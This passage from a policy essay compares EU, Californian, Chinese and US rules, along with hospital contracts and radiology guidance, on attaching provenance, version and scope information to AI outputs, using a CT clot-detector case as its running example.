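Article 13 of the AI Act is more relevant to that doctor. It requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use that cover its maker, intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. AI in medical devices often counts as high-risk. But the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and they will generally not apply to systems already on the market unless the design changes significantly, so version 3.2 of the clot detector might never have to comply. Even when Article 13 applies, the maker can put these facts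 in a document that comes with the product and is not required to send "tested on adults" with the 16-year-old's result.

### California's version number and platform duty

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in 2025 to move the start date to 2 August 2026. The act applies only to images, video and audio. Each covered file must carry a hidden disclosure with the name of the AI system's maker, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The maker can put these details in the file or provide a link to a permanent web page that contains them.

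With this disclosure, a newspaper could find every picture it had published from version 3.5 of an image generator, which it could not do with the EU's mark. But the act leaves out text. It also covers only generative systems with more than a million monthly users, so the clot detector is outside it on both counts.

The 2025 amendments extend the duty to companies that handle the file later. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check uploaded files for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and must let users inspect it. As far as technically feasible, they must also not knowingly strip that data. The duty covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users, so it should include the sites that lost records in the tests described earlier.

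Keeping the record may not be enough, because a compressed copy of the flood picture won't match the hash in its old Content Credential. The site would have to sign a new manifest for the copy, and the act doesn't clearly require it to do so.

Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must offer a similar hidden disclosure. As more real photos carry one, a missing disclosure will become a better reason to suspect a photo.

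### China's metadata field

China's rules took effect 11 months before the EU's and California's, and they specify the format most precisely. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025, along with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The measures call for visible labels in many cases and for a hidden label in each generated file's metadata. In simplified form, the flood picture's hidden label might look like this:

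```
AIGC
  Label:               1          <- AI-generated
  ContentProducer:     (the generator company's name or code)
  ProduceID:           (the picture's number)
  ContentPropagator:   (the platform's name or code)
  PropagateID:         (the platform's number for the picture)
```

The label field has three values. A platform uses the first if the file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated. Without such metadata, the platform marks the content as *possibly* AI-generated if the user declares that AI made it. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as *suspected*. The values form a simple scale of confidence that AI made the content, but they don't indicate whether the content is accurate.

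There is no separate field for the model or its version, so an investigator would have to give the company the content number and ask which ones were used. This works for a government that can compel an answer, but less well for a foreign newspaper. The measures prohibit malicious removal or forgery of labels, but they set no fines of their own and refer violations to existing laws.

A fixed format avoids some of the mismatches between generators and platforms that the audits found elsewhere. It doesn't help with pasted text, which has no file metadata to hold the hidden label. Companies that sell worldwide also have to write one record for China and another for everywhere else.

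### The US rule that covered scope

The US rule on source attributes came closest to requiring the scope information in the CT case. The 31 facts it covers about each predictive tool include the intended use, the intended patients, and cautions against using the tool for particular tasks or populations. "Not tested on patients under 18" would fit well under the cautions.

The rule required developers to complete the entries only for tools supplied as part of their own software, not for a clot detector that the hospital bought separately. For some entries, such as results from tests at outside hospitals, developers could state that no information was available. The entries described the tool and were not attached to its outputs, so a result sent to another hospital would arrive without them.

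The penalty for missing entries was the possible loss of certification, with no fine for each one. Losing certification matters because Medicare pays less to hospitals that don't use certified software. This is a less direct version of the payment rule for CT scanners, and it reached almost every large record system in the country.

The government proposed withdrawing the requirement in December 2025 and decided to do so in October 2026, Nonalgorithmic reported. Developers can keep publishing the descriptions, but a hospital that depends on them should now require them in its contract.

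### Contracts, certification and radiologists' guidance

A contract can require facts that no current law does. The hospital in the CT case could ask for these terms:

1. Every result includes the software version and the tested age range, in the fields of a named revision of a named profile.
2. Every result includes either a calibrated probability or a code meaning "not supplied".
3. The maker announces each new version in advance and supplies new calibration figures.
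4. Before the final payment, the hospital sends 20 test scans through the system, including some from teenagers, and checks the fields in the archive, the patient record and the doctor's screen.

The fourth term matters most, because the first three only produce promises. DLA Piper similarly advises companies that buy generative AI to ask for testable answers about which outputs the vendor marks and whether the marks survive the buyer's normal processing.

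Large hospital groups can probably get such terms, but a rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. If 50 hospitals each write their own clause, vendors have to support 50 sets of fields, so it's better for buyers to cite one shared profile. A contract also binds only the parties that sign it, so the second hospital in the earlier example, which receives the result but never bought the detector, has no agreement with the detector's maker.

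Certification can spare buyers from each repeating the same tests, but TRUSTe's record shows why they need to check what the certifier examined. The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme, launched in 2024, recognizes hospitals and imaging practices that manage AI responsibly. The badge applies to the facility and doesn't show that any detector's results contain particular fields.

The American College of Radiology's newest guidance is the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which its Council approved at its 2026 annual meeting. Under the text put to the Council, makers should document each software version and warn customers before deploying a new one. The text only encourages them to supply confidence scores, where regulation allows, and the software's intended age groups. What appears to be an earlier draft included the item on confidence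 scores but not the one on age groups.

The text gives firmer advice to practices, which should keep an inventory of every AI product with its name, version, intended use and intended patients, and monitor each product's calibration. A practice that treats both adults and children but chooses an adult-only product should document its reasons and a plan for the children. The text also advises against permanently storing AI outputs that a qualified doctor has not incorporated into the normal report, which might have kept an unreviewed "embolism: yes" out of a hospital's record.

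The inventory could make up for the missing scope field. *AI Results* already requires a version number in each result, so the hospital's software could look up version 3.2 in the inventory, find "adults only" and compare it with the patient's age. This works only inside that hospital, and only if its software can search the inventory.

The parameter also has little power to compel compliance. It states that it is an educational tool and is not intended to set a legal standard of care. A court might still consider it, since it cites a judge's opinion that specialty guidelines can help to determine the duty owed to a patient. For now, it probably has most of its effect through ARCH-AI, which guides facilities towards many of the same practices.

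### Objections to compulsion

A compulsory standard can be expensive to meet. The CT payment rule put up to a third of outpatient scanners at risk of replacement. Adding a version number costs much less than replacing a scanner, but an old archive that can't store the new fields may need an expensive upgrade, which would be hardest for small hospitals to afford. Applying a rule only to new products reduces the cost but leaves existing products like version 3.2 outside the rule for years. Late technical standards also made compliance with the EU's high-risk rules more burdensome than expected, which is partly why the EU postponed them. XR-29, by contrast, was finished before Congress attached a penalty to it.

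A compulsory record could compromise the privacy of a photographer or a patient. Lawmakers can limit this risk by requiring facts about the system and leaving out facts about the person. California's act distinguishes these two kinds of provenance data, and its platform duty protects only data about the system. The EU code calls on signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata it encourages. Some risk remains, because although a stranger can learn nothing from a unique identifier, the generator's maker may be able to use it to find the user's account in its logs. A law that requires identifiers should therefore restrict who can obtain those logs.

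Makers have a reasonable case for withholding prompts, training data and details of a model's design as trade secrets. They have a weak case for withholding the facts that the CT result needed. A version number reveals almost nothing, and US regulators already require makers of AI medical devices to include test performance in the product's instructions. If a configuration is sensitive, the maker can send an identifier for it and keep the details for an investigator.

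The best argument against requiring a confidence number is that it can create false precision. A maker forced to supply one may invent it, and a doctor may then trust "87%" more than a plain "yes". Even the X-ray dose report has a similar problem, because its standard dose figures refer to a plastic cylinder rather than the patient. Those figures are still useful to people who know what they measure, so a law could require the sender to state what kind of number it is sending, or that it has none, and leave the number itself optional. Regulators would also have to allow confidence scores. The radiologists' guidance asks for them only where regulation permits, so some makers may not be free to add one to a product already on sale.

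Compulsory fields can become a box-ticking exercise, as they did with P3P, where sites faced a penalty for leaving the code out but none for getting it wrong. Hospital staff who never opened a model card might also see the fields as box-ticking. A regulator could reverse P3P's incentives by fining false values and accepting "unknown" without a fine. It would have to start with the facts it can check. An inspector can compare 50 version numbers with the detector's installation log in an afternoon, and can compare the age range with the maker's instructions for use. Checking whether a stated confidence of 87% is a calibrated probability takes hundreds of confirmed diagnoses, so a rule on confidence would need a registry such as the College's Assess-AI to supply the evidence, much as ground stations do for aircraft accuracy codes.
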